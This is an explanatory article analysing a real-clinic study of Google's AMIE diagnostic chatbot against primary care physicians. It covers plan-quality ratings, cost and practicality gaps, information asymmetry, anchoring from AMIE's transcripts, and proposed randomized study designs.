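| | PCP | 0 | 5 | 6 | 87 | 4.84 | |

The paper's abstract gives the p-values but not the averages. It reports no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but not that the PCPs scored higher on both. Their lead was tiny in safety and about a quarter of a point in appropriateness. The appropriateness lead was nearly the same as their lead in practicality, and would probably have been significant under a more lenient correction.

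Leading on all four questions is less impressive than leading in four independent comparisons, because the same evaluators scored the same plans each time and one fault can lower a plan's scores on several questions. An unnecessary specialist referral, for example, is both expensive and hard to arrange.

Most of AMIE's plans did well even on cost, with 66 of 98 getting the top score of 5. Together, AMIE's plans fell 51 points short of a perfect total, and the 15 plans that scored 3 or lower account for 34 of those points. Only three of the PCPs' plans scored that low. The paper doesn't describe what AMIE's 15 low-scoring plans had in common, which would be more useful to know than the average.

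### The lowest scores

No PCP's plan scored 2 on any question. AMIE's plans received twelve such scores: four for appropriateness, four for cost-effectiveness, two for practicality and two for safety. These could belong to as few as four plans or as many as twelve. Each score is the median of three evaluators' ratings, so at least two evaluators gave the plan a 2 or lower on that question.

The two plans rated 2 for safety are the most worrying, because that score is one step above the score for a plan that would probably cause avoidable harm. AMIE may have recommended something dangerous or left out something urgent, but the paper doesn't describe either plan.

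AMIE had two plans with a score of 2 and the PCPs had none, but two plans are too few to show that AMIE's were less safe in general. If AMIE and the PCPs were equally likely to receive a score of 2, both scores would go to the same group half the time. The 95% interval for AMIE's rate of such plans is about 0.2% to 7%, and the PCPs' true rate could be as high as 4%.

AMIE wrote these plans after each chat had ended, so they aren't covered by the study's best-known safety result, that supervisors never had to stop a chat. The plans put nobody at risk, because neither patients nor PCPs saw them.

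### How the PCPs could lead on every question and still tie overall

The scores and the direct comparison look contradictory, but two invented patients show how they can fit together:

| Question | Patient 1: AMIE | Patient 1: PCP | Patient 2: AMIE | Patient 2: PCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Cost-effectiveness | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Practicality | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

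Both of the first patient's plans are excellent. The evaluators slightly prefer AMIE's because it explains more clearly when to seek emergency care, but 5 is the highest score they can give. For the second patient, they slightly prefer the PCP's plan because AMIE's includes an unnecessary scan. AMIE and the PCPs have each won one comparison, but the PCPs have the higher average on all four questions. The direct comparison counts wins, whereas the averages also depend on how far a plan falls short and don't reflect a preference between plans that both have top marks.

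The published counts show that evaluators often preferred AMIE's plans even when they didn't score higher for practicality or cost-effectiveness. Only seven of the PCPs' plans scored below the maximum of 5 for practicality, so AMIE's can't have scored higher in more than seven cases. The evaluators preferred AMIE's plan overall in 25 cases, so in at least 18 of those it did not score higher for practicality. By the same reasoning, it did not score higher for cost-effectiveness in at least 13 of the 25.

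The paper doesn't record the evaluators' reasons, but they must have liked something else about those plans. It may have been their appropriateness, since 24 of the PCPs' plans scored below 5 on that question, or a quality that none of the four questions covers, such as how much advice the patient gets. The evaluators may also have cared less about cost than about whether a plan dealt with the problem.

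Both results matter. A physician choosing between two plans for one patient might reasonably ignore a modest difference in cost, but a clinic with thousands of urgent care visits a year could not, because the differences would add up.

### Missing information, longer lists and more tests

Brodeur and colleagues think AMIE's plans scored lower on cost and practicality because it had less information. It couldn't examine the patient or open the medical record, so it was right to keep more conditions on its list, which meant more tests. PCPs could narrow the list before ordering tests. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam give much the same explanation and call the gaps "expected".

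Suppose a 38-year-old man has had a blocked, aching ear for four days and can't hear well on that side. From the conversation alone, AMIE might reasonably list five causes:

| Possible cause | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| Earwax | Look in the ear |
| Infection of the ear canal | Look in the ear, and perhaps take a swab |
| Infection behind the eardrum | Look at the eardrum |
| Problem with the jaw joint | Press on the joint, and perhaps refer him to a dentist |
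| Sudden hearing loss from the inner ear | Arrange a hearing test and refer him to a specialist |

The last cause is uncommon, but AMIE would be right to include it, because treatment works best when it starts early. If AMIE proposes a check for every cause it lists, its plan contains a swab, a hearing test and two referrals. The PCP looks in the ear, sees a plug of wax and removes it. The man can hear again, so the PCP's plan needs no tests.

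This example supports the researchers' explanation only in part. Missing information can explain why AMIE's lists were long, but not fully why its plans were expensive, because a longer list makes a plan expensive only if the plan orders everything at once. Suppose the hearing test and the specialist visit cost $300 together, and looking in the ear makes both unnecessary for eight in ten such patients. Ordering both for everyone costs $300 a patient, while ordering them only for those whose ear looks normal costs an average of $60 a patient. AMIE couldn't look in the ear, but it could have proposed that someone look first, since every patient already had an appointment.

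The researchers partly accept this, since they also conclude that AMIE needs further work on cost and practicality. They present the link between missing information and expensive plans as likely rather than measured. They don't report how many tests or referrals were in AMIE's or the physicians' plans.

If the physical examination explains much of the gap, the gap should be smaller for telehealth visits, because a PCP on a video call can't look in an ear or press on a knee. Comparing the ratings by type of visit would partly test this, but the paper doesn't break them down that way, and with only 98 patients the result might not have been clear.

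### Do AI systems recommend too much by default?

Another possibility is that language models tend to recommend more care than physicians do, even when both have similar information. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes a study in which Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues gave 24 AI systems the presenting information from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits in the United States and had each system write a plan. They then priced every test and referral in the systems' plans and the treating physicians' plans at the rates paid by Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans.

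The AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans. Extra tests and referrals contributed about equally to the difference. The AI systems also recommended nearly twice as many new medications as the physicians did. Physicians ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits, but every AI system recommended some in those visits, often a standard panel. Systems built for medicine did not recommend less care than general chatbots.

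The researchers also told the systems to be cost-conscious, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. This instruction gave them no new information about the patient, so it should have made little difference if missing information were the only reason for the extra tests. The systems could therefore have avoided some of those tests with the information they already had, and the same may be true of AMIE.

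The 24 systems are only loosely comparable to AMIE because they worked from notes, while AMIE interviewed its patients. They may also have lacked examination findings. The gap that remained after the instruction could come from missing information, a persistent tendency to order tests, or both.

AI systems don't always choose the more expensive course. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports on a peer-reviewed study in which Microsoft's MAI-DxO system diagnosed more accurately than generalist physicians and chose tests with lower estimated costs. The study simulated sequential diagnosis, so the system could use one result to decide whether it needed another test. AMIE had to write its whole plan at once. A version that could revise its plan after the PCP's examination might have done better on cost.

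### Knowing the clinic

Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam add a cause that the paper's discussion doesn't state explicitly, the PCPs' experience at this particular clinic. This explanation fits the practicality scores especially well, since a PCP there knows which scans are available the same week and which specialists have long waiting lists.

The PCPs' plans had another advantage on this question because they came from the medical record, where a clinician had already begun to carry them out. If a PCP wanted a scan but the next free slot was a month away, the PCP could change the plan, and the panel would extract the changed version, whereas AMIE never had to book anything. Regardless of what the PCPs knew about their patients, this difference could explain why 91 of their plans scored 5 for practicality and the other seven scored 4.

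If a lack of local knowledge is the main cause, developers could fix it fairly easily by giving AMIE a list of the clinic's services and waiting times. Evaluators could then rate its plans again. The list would help less with cost, because a test can be quick to arrange but still unnecessary.

### Evaluators from the same hospital

The evaluators, most of them the PCPs' colleagues, may have shared the PCPs' views on when back pain needs a scan or a cough needs an X-ray. A plan based on different but equally defensible views could have seemed wasteful to them.

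If the raters had generally preferred their colleagues' plans, the side-by-side verdicts should have favored the physicians, but they were almost exactly even. A narrower preference for local testing habits is harder to dismiss, since it would mainly affect the ratings for cost and practicality, where the gaps were significant. The Stanford study used prices instead of opinions and still found that AI plans were more expensive, so the general pattern of higher cost doesn't depend on who does the rating.

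### Effects of the disguise

Gemini's rewriting of the plans into six short steps could have made either side look more economical, as the invented cough case showed. Two other features could have lowered AMIE's ratings on cost. One is the rule against mentioning the upcoming appointment, since the cheapest next step was often to have the PCP examine the patient. Suppose AMIE had advised the man with the blocked ear to have it examined on Thursday and to get a hearing test only if it looked normal. Gemini could remove the appointment and keep the condition, but a careless rewrite would drop both and leave a plan that simply orders a hearing test.

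The researchers also cut AMIE's lists of diagnoses to the length of the PCPs' lists, but they didn't cut its plans to match. If the man's PCP recorded only earwax, the evaluators would see only earwax on AMIE's list, followed by a plan with a hearing test and a specialist referral. Those steps made sense for the inner-ear problem, which was no longer on the list. Evaluators could still have found the reason for them in AMIE's chat with the patient, but anyone who judged the plan by the list alone would have thought them pointless.

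This might also help explain why AMIE's disadvantage was larger for the cost of its plans (0.37 points) than for the quality of its lists (0.16). Shortening the lists hid how broad they were, but the plans still included the tests that the longer lists had prompted. Finding that longer original lists went with lower cost scores would therefore fit both this explanation and the researchers'. Having evaluators rate the plans again alongside AMIE's full lists would help distinguish the two.

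AMIE probably scored lower on cost because of missing information and its tendency to recommend too much. The mismatch between lists and plans may have exaggerated the difference. The practicality gap probably had more to do with the PCPs knowing the clinic and having to make their plans work. The published data don't show how much each cause contributed.

### Published examples and outside comment

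The paper includes no sample plans from AMIE or the PCPs, before or after rewriting, though reading a few pairs would help a physician judge these explanations. Its appendices contain the rating questions, the rewriting instructions and the full counts. Readers can see that 15 of AMIE's plans scored 3 or lower on cost, but they can't read those plans to decide whether they agree with the scores.

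There is little independent comment on the plan ratings. Yesil, a physician who writes about medical AI, overstates the physicians' advantage in concluding that human doctors "still write better treatment plans" and that they "consistently outperformed" AMIE on cost-effectiveness and practicality. The evaluators liked AMIE's plans overall about as often as the PCPs', and their scores covered tests and follow-up as well as treatment. On cost, the counts imply that the PCP's plan scored higher in between 20 and 32 cases, while both plans received a 5 in at least 54. But Yesil is right that the study doesn't establish clinical equivalence.

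Andrew Parsons, a University of Virginia physician who studies how doctors make treatment decisions, gives a more general reason to expect a gap. In *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (The Conversation, 2026), which is not about AMIE, Parsons describes diagnosis as largely matching a patient to a familiar pattern, which language models do well. Management requires setting priorities, and the diagnosis alone often doesn't settle them.

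The man with the blocked ear illustrates the distinction, since listing five causes is a different skill from deciding which check can wait. But AMIE's results fit this account only in part. Its plans did worse on the questions closest to setting priorities but were comparable to the physicians' in the overall ratings. In an earlier test with actors, according to Google, AMIE's plans were also more precise and closer to guidelines than those of 21 primary care doctors.

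### Nobody carried out AMIE's plans

Only the PCPs' plans were used to treat patients, so AMIE's plans had no outcomes to compare with theirs. The ratings are instead physicians' predictions about how each plan would turn out, based on six short steps.

The study doesn't report how the 98 patients fared, although the chart-review panel had eight weeks of records for each of them. Those records might show whether the problem cleared up or the patient needed emergency care. Even if the study had reported outcomes for the PCPs' plans, there would have been no outcomes for AMIE's plans to compare them with.

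Nor did the study measure costs. In health economics, cost-effectiveness compares the extra money a plan costs with the extra health it produces:

(cost of plan A − cost of plan B) / (health gained with A − health gained with B)

The evaluators did not have either figure for the two plans, only their opinion of whether each plan used too many resources. It is reasonable to ask physicians for this opinion, but they may overestimate or underestimate a plan's use of resources.

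Suppose AMIE's plan for the blocked ear costs $300 more per patient than the PCP's, and in one patient in a hundred it catches an inner-ear problem that the PCP would have missed. Each case caught then costs an extra $30,000. Whether this is good value depends on how much hearing early treatment saves, and on how many of the other 99 patients get a false alarm that leads to further tests. An evaluator who gives the plan a 2 for cost-effectiveness is in effect guessing all of these numbers.

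The researchers could have answered the question of cost without changing anyone's care, by pricing the tests and referrals in all 196 original plans as the Stanford researchers did. Measuring the benefit would be much harder, because some patients would have to receive the care AMIE recommended, under a physician's supervision, while similar patients received their PCP's usual care.

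## What each side knew, and how that affects the result

AMIE used only one text chat with the patient. The PCP talked to the patient in person or on a call, and had the medical record, usually a physical examination, and the transcript of AMIE's chat with its list of possible diagnoses. The extra information should have helped the PCPs. Reading AMIE's list could have made their diagnoses better or worse, and probably made them more like AMIE's. Every patient in the study used AMIE, so there is no record of what the PCPs would have decided without it.

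| Information | AMIE | PCP |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's account | One text chat, up to five days before the visit | A live conversation, plus AMIE's transcript and summary |
| Medical record | No | Yes |
| Physical examination | No | Yes in person, limited by telehealth |
| Tone of voice | No | Yes |
| The other side's possible diagnoses | No | Yes, in the transcript |
| The other side's management plan | No | No |

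AMIE was good at collecting information that patients could tell it. Brodeur and colleagues report that the clinical evaluators gave it top marks for drawing out the main complaint in 97 of 98 cases. The evaluators also rated it favorably on past medical history in 91 of the 95 chats they could score, and on medication history in 90 of 94. The information AMIE lacked was mostly what a patient can't supply, such as the look of an eardrum, or may not remember, such as the result of last year's kidney test.

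The PCP also saw the patient later. Within a few days, a spreading rash or a new fever might settle a diagnosis that was still uncertain during the chat with AMIE. Between the chat and the PCP visit, the patient also talked with the AI supervisor, who corrected any mistakes AMIE had made. Patients could tell the PCP what they had learned from the supervisor, but that conversation came too late for AMIE to use.

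AMIE had the advantage of time, since its chat didn't have to fit into an appointment slot. But the PCPs could also benefit from this by reading the transcript.

### What the PCPs reported about the transcript

The researchers surveyed PCPs after each of the 98 visits and got 60 responses. In 16 of the 60, the PCP had not had a chance to review the transcript or summary. Transcripts were slow to arrive because AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's record system, so staff had to store each one securely and then email it.

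The other 44 surveys include the PCPs' answers on whether the chat may have changed what they did during the visit:

| Answer | Surveys (of 44) |
|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 9 |
| Probably yes | 16 |
| Neither yes nor no | 10 |
| Probably no | 5 |
| Definitely no | 3 |
| No answer | 1 |

In 25 of the 44 visits (57%), the PCP thought that the chat had definitely or probably made a difference. The 95% confidence interval is about 42% to 71%. The share for the whole study is less certain because 38 surveys are missing. It could be anywhere from 25 of 98 visits, if none of the PCPs in those visits changed anything, to 63 of 98, if all of them did.

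The question covered any change in behavior, from a different opening question to a different diagnosis. In interviews, the ten PCPs with the most study patients mainly described changes in how the visit went. They spent less time collecting information and more time checking it, and had more room for counseling. They compared AMIE's transcripts and summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, which suggests they found the material useful but still checked it.

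PCPs called the material helpful in 33 of the 44 visits, a figure that Live Well News also gives for the *Lancet* version, and said they trusted the information in 28. Only one survey described preparing with AMIE as somewhat harmful, and none as very harmful. The survey could have missed some harm, because PCPs filled it in after the visit but before the eight-week chart review. A PCP whom AMIE's list had led to the wrong diagnosis would usually not have known it yet.

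PCPs may also have been influenced without noticing. Someone who reads "acid reflux" before meeting a patient may ask more about heartburn and less about everything else. Physicians call giving too much weight to an early idea "anchoring". In interviews, the AI supervisors mentioned it as a risk of relying on AMIE.

### Why the study can't separate the two effects

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has had a burning pain on one side of her back for two days. She has no rash when she chats with AMIE, which lists a muscle strain, a kidney stone and shingles, in that order. Three days later she sees her PCP, who finds a few small blisters near her waistband and diagnoses shingles.

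The PCP may have found the blisters during a routine examination and made the diagnosis from information that AMIE didn't have. Or the PCP may have looked for them because the transcript mentioned shingles, in which case AMIE contributed to the diagnosis. The diagnosis in the chart would be shingles either way, and the evaluators would give the PCP's list the same score.

The evaluators might score AMIE's list poorly. Because the PCP recorded one diagnosis, the researchers would cut AMIE's list to its first entry, muscle strain, and the evaluators would not see that it had included shingles. The PCPs' extra information could therefore put AMIE at a disadvantage in two ways, by making the PCPs' answers more accurate and by shortening their lists, which would shorten AMIE's too.

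AMIE's list could also have made the PCP's diagnosis worse. Suppose the blisters don't appear until the day after the visit. A PCP working alone might consider shingles, but one who has just read "muscle strain" at the top of AMIE's list might settle for that. Both sides would then make the same mistake, and the evaluators would probably rate their lists as equal.

The same problem affects the totals. Suppose AMIE and the PCPs each produce a good list for 80 of 100 patients. The PCPs could have reached that number in very different ways:

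| PCPs' good lists (of 100) | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From talking to the patient | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Change from records and examination | +10 | +10 | +20 |
| Change from reading AMIE's list | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Total that the study records | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Total if they had never seen AMIE's list | 80 | 70 | 90 |

In scenario A, PCPs working without AMIE do exactly as well as AMIE. In scenario B they do worse, and seeing AMIE's list raises their score to match AMIE's. In scenario C they do better, and seeing the list lowers their score. A single-arm study would record the same 80 in all three scenarios. A comparison group of PCPs who had seen nothing from AMIE would supply the last row of the table. Measuring how much the records and examination contributed would require another group that worked without them.

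The researchers could have looked for signs that AMIE's material influenced the PCPs by comparing ratings from the 44 visits where the PCP had read it with those from the 16 where the PCP had not, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. In some of the 16 visits, the material probably arrived too late to be read, so the two groups may have been fairly similar. Even so, the comparison would have detected only a very large effect. About two-thirds of the diagnosis lists were tied overall, and with groups this small, the margin of error on a difference in tie rates would be about 27 percentage points.

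AMIE could also have influenced those 16 visits, because the patients had seen its possible diagnoses and could mention them to the PCP. PCPs also said in interviews that patients arrived with a more organized account of their problem. A patient who has just answered AMIE's questions about a sore knee may give the PCP a better history, even if the PCP never opens the transcript.

### What happens when clinicians see an AI's answer

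Larger studies have the same difficulty. A systematic review, *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (2026), covers a set of 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians could see an AI system's list of diagnoses. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and its first entry in 60.9%. The review treats these figures as a measure of agreement, not accuracy, because the clinicians could see the list before they chose.

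Agreement that high could mean that the software was usually right, that clinicians tended to accept its suggestions, or both. With 102,059 visits, chance is unlikely to explain the result, but a larger sample can't separate these explanations. A larger AMIE study with the same design would have the same problem.

The review also describes two randomized studies of whether AI improves clinicians' diagnoses. In one, 121 telehealth providers assessed cases of possible strep throat, and those with AI support made better predictions. But the researchers had designed the AI's advice to be correct, so the study couldn't show what happens when the advice is wrong. In the other, 50 clinicians, most of them internal medicine physicians, worked through cases with either GPT-4 or conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning.

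AMIE's transcript may have raised the PCPs' scores, particularly when AMIE suggested something the PCP would have missed. But it didn't necessarily do so, because a PCP can ignore a good suggestion or accept a bad one, and the first diagnosis AMIE listed was wrong in 43 of the 98 cases.

### Was the comparison fair?

Brodeur and colleagues gave the two sides different conditions on purpose, so that each could work in what they call its most natural form.

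Letting the physicians examine patients and read their medical records makes sense if the question is how a chatbot's advice compares with the care patients normally get. Normal care includes both, so a test without them would underestimate it. But a test of which side reasons better would have to give both sides the same information.

The study also falls somewhat short of the first standard, because the PCPs would normally have met the patient without a chatbot's transcript. Sending them the transcript made sense for the study's main purpose of seeing whether AMIE could fit into a clinic's work, but it made the comparison of diagnoses harder to interpret.

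The researchers acknowledge much of this. They write that the single-arm design and the safety oversight make it hard to evaluate the comparison meaningfully, and that their method "favored physicians who had more context", including AMIE's transcript and summary. They are probably right that the records and the examination favored the physicians. The transcript's effect is less clear. If it sometimes led PCPs to repeat AMIE's mistakes, it favored AMIE by removing a lead the PCPs would otherwise have had.

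The researchers emphasize in their conclusion that AMIE and the PCPs had similar overall quality even though AMIE had only a text chat. That is impressive, but routine complaints and the PCPs' access to AMIE's list may explain some of the similarity.

The researchers also expect AMIE to do better with more information. That is plausible, especially for complaints that can be diagnosed by sight, but their study didn't test it. Medical records also contain outdated diagnoses and irrelevant results, so AMIE would have to pick out what mattered. *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) describes a version that can hold video consultations, which Google has tested in simulated settings. Video could let AMIE see a rash, but AMIE still couldn't press on an abdomen to check for tenderness.

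### How other studies divided the information

Four other studies compared AI with physicians under different conditions. Google's first study with actors appeared in *Nature* in 2025. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (*Nature*, 2026) is the final version of the study in which actors had several visits each. The Cedars-Sinai study of virtual urgent care by Zeltzer and colleagues was published in 2025, and a Beth Israel Deaconess study of emergency records appeared in *Science* in April 2026.

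| Study | What both sides shared | What was still unequal |
|---|---|---|
| First actor study (159 cases) | The same scripted patients, text chat only | Physicians don't normally work by text chat |
| Multi-visit actor study (100 scenarios) | The same scripted patients, text chat only | The same, and AMIE had a separate component for consulting guidelines |
| Cedars-Sinai (461 visits) | The same real patients, no hands-on examination | Physicians gave their answers after the AI and could draw on its suggestions |
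| Emergency records | The same written records of real patients | Physicians couldn't question or examine the patients |
| AMIE in urgent care (98 visits) | The same real patients | PCPs had records, usually an examination, and AMIE's transcript |

In the first actor study, AMIE and the physicians started with the same information, so AMIE's higher ratings on 30 of 32 measures can't come from better access to the patient. The better interviewer could still learn more, but interviewing was part of the skill being tested. A more serious problem is that the physicians weren't used to consulting by text. A doctor who types slowly may ask fewer questions, and so appear to diagnose less well than they would in person.

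The multi-visit study compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians, and specialists rated AMIE's management reasoning as non-inferior overall. The urgent care study couldn't support that conclusion because it had no non-inferiority margin. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports that AMIE did better than the physicians at the first visit on the overall appropriateness of the plan and on follow-up recommendations. The physicians caught up over later visits but didn't outperform AMIE in any area.

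In Boston, by contrast, the PCPs scored significantly higher than AMIE on cost-effectiveness and practicality. The examination and the medical record may well have contributed to this difference, but the two studies also used different versions of AMIE, different questions and different raters. In the study with actors, nobody had to book real scans, and the scenarios were designed to reflect UK guidelines, which may have suited a system built to consult guidelines.

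Raters in the Cedars-Sinai study preferred the AI's recommendations nearly twice as often as the physicians', even though the physicians had more information. The physicians talked to the patients after the software had made its assessment, and the visits were AI-assisted, so their final recommendations could take account of what it had suggested. The software was quite different from AMIE, though. Brodeur and colleagues describe it as a combination of machine-learning models and fixed rules, so its results are weak evidence of how a language model would do.

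The emergency study came closest to giving both sides the same facts, since a language model and physicians worked from the same written records. Brodeur and Rodman worked on both this study and the AMIE study. The model did better than the physicians, and the title of the 2025 preprint, which Brodeur and colleagues cite, describes the model's performance as "superhuman". The emergency study is a cleaner test of reasoning than the urgent care study, but a narrower one, because other clinicians had already asked the questions, examined the patients and decided what to write down. It therefore can't show whether an AI system would have collected the right information by itself, which is much of what AMIE had to do.

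### Recording the PCP's answer first

The simplest way to find out what AMIE's list did to the PCPs' answers would be to have them answer twice:

1. AMIE interviews the patient but doesn't present any diagnoses.
2. The PCP sees the patient without the transcript, then records a list of diagnoses and a plan that nobody can change afterwards.
3. The PCP reads AMIE's transcript and list, and records a second list and plan.
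4. Evaluators rate AMIE's answers and both of the PCP's, without knowing which is which.

Comparing the PCP's first answers with AMIE's would show how each did without seeing the other's work. The changes between the PCP's first and second answers would show how often seeing AMIE's list led the PCP to correct a mistake and how often it led them to make one. The urgent care study collected the PCPs' lists only once, in a survey after the visit, when those who had received the transcript could already have read it.

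Step 1 is feasible, because Google has already tested a similar arrangement with simulated patients. In that study, AMIE took the history and sent its diagnoses and plan only to a supervising physician.

This design wouldn't need many patients, because each PCP's first answer serves as the comparison for the second. If seeing AMIE's list led PCPs to replace a poor list with a good one for 12% of patients, and a good list with a poor one for 2%, a study of about 110 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That is roughly the size of this study.

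The drawback is that PCPs would read the transcript at the end of the visit instead of using it to prepare. A PCP who has already told a patient she has a muscle strain may be reluctant to change the diagnosis ten minutes later. The same list might have had more influence, good or bad, if the PCP had read it beforehand.

### Randomizing the visits

A randomized trial would avoid that problem. All patients could chat with AMIE, again without seeing its diagnoses, and the researchers would send the transcript to the PCP for a randomly chosen half of them. Evaluators could then compare AMIE with the PCPs who hadn't read a transcript, and compare those PCPs with the ones who had. If a chat revealed an emergency, the supervisor would have to tell the PCP about it, regardless of the patient's group.

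To measure the effect of the chat itself, the trial would also need patients who never used AMIE. Comparing them with patients who did would show whether answering AMIE's questions helps people explain their problem. The researchers could also follow every group to see which patients recovered sooner or needed fewer return visits.

Such a trial would have to be much larger. If reading AMIE's material raised the share of good lists from 70% to 80%, the researchers would need about 290 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The Boston practice took most of eight months to complete 100 chats. At that pace, 580 patients would take nearly four years, so several clinics would have to take part.

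PCPs with patients in both groups might also start asking AMIE's questions of patients whose transcripts they hadn't seen, which would make the groups more alike. Researchers can reduce this effect by randomizing whole clinics or periods of time. Brodeur and colleagues cite a trial of older diagnostic software in emergency patients, in which several hospitals each alternated between periods with and without the software.

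They also cite a randomized trial, published in January 2026, of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. Consultations became more efficient, and those involved thought care was better coordinated. That trial tested a different system for a different purpose, but it shows that researchers can run randomized trials of this kind of chat in real clinics.

Neither design would give AMIE and the PCPs the same information, since only the PCPs would have the record and the examination. To make the information equal, researchers could later give AMIE the record and the examination findings, without the PCP's conclusions, and have it rewrite its list of diagnoses and its management plan. Comparing the two sets of answers would show how much the missing information had worsened its first answers.

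The researchers could also give physicians only the information AMIE had, using the 98 transcripts they already have. Physicians who had never met the patients could read the transcripts with AMIE's diagnoses removed and write their own lists of diagnoses. This would require no new patients and would show whether physicians do any better than AMIE when they have only a chat to go on. The test would be imperfect because the physicians would be limited to the questions AMIE asked.

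### A nationwide trial

Google has a randomized trial under way with a different US healthcare provider, Included Health. Schaekermann and Chen announced it in February 2026 in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. The plan was to recruit patients across the country and compare Google's conversational AI with standard clinical practice in virtual care. Google reported in June that the study had launched, but it doesn't appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

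The trial should address some of the limitations of the Boston study. It has a comparison group, so it can test whether care with the AI differs from usual care. Because the care is virtual, clinicians won't be able to physically examine patients. This removes one of the PCPs' advantages, although clinicians may still have medical records that the AI lacks.

The planned study may not settle how AMIE's own diagnoses compare with a clinician's. Schaekermann and Chen don't say how many patients will take part, which outcomes the researchers will measure or whether clinicians will record their diagnoses before seeing the AI's. They say the system draws on AMIE and two other Google research projects, one on personal health data and one on finding health information online, so it may differ considerably from the version that patients used in Boston.
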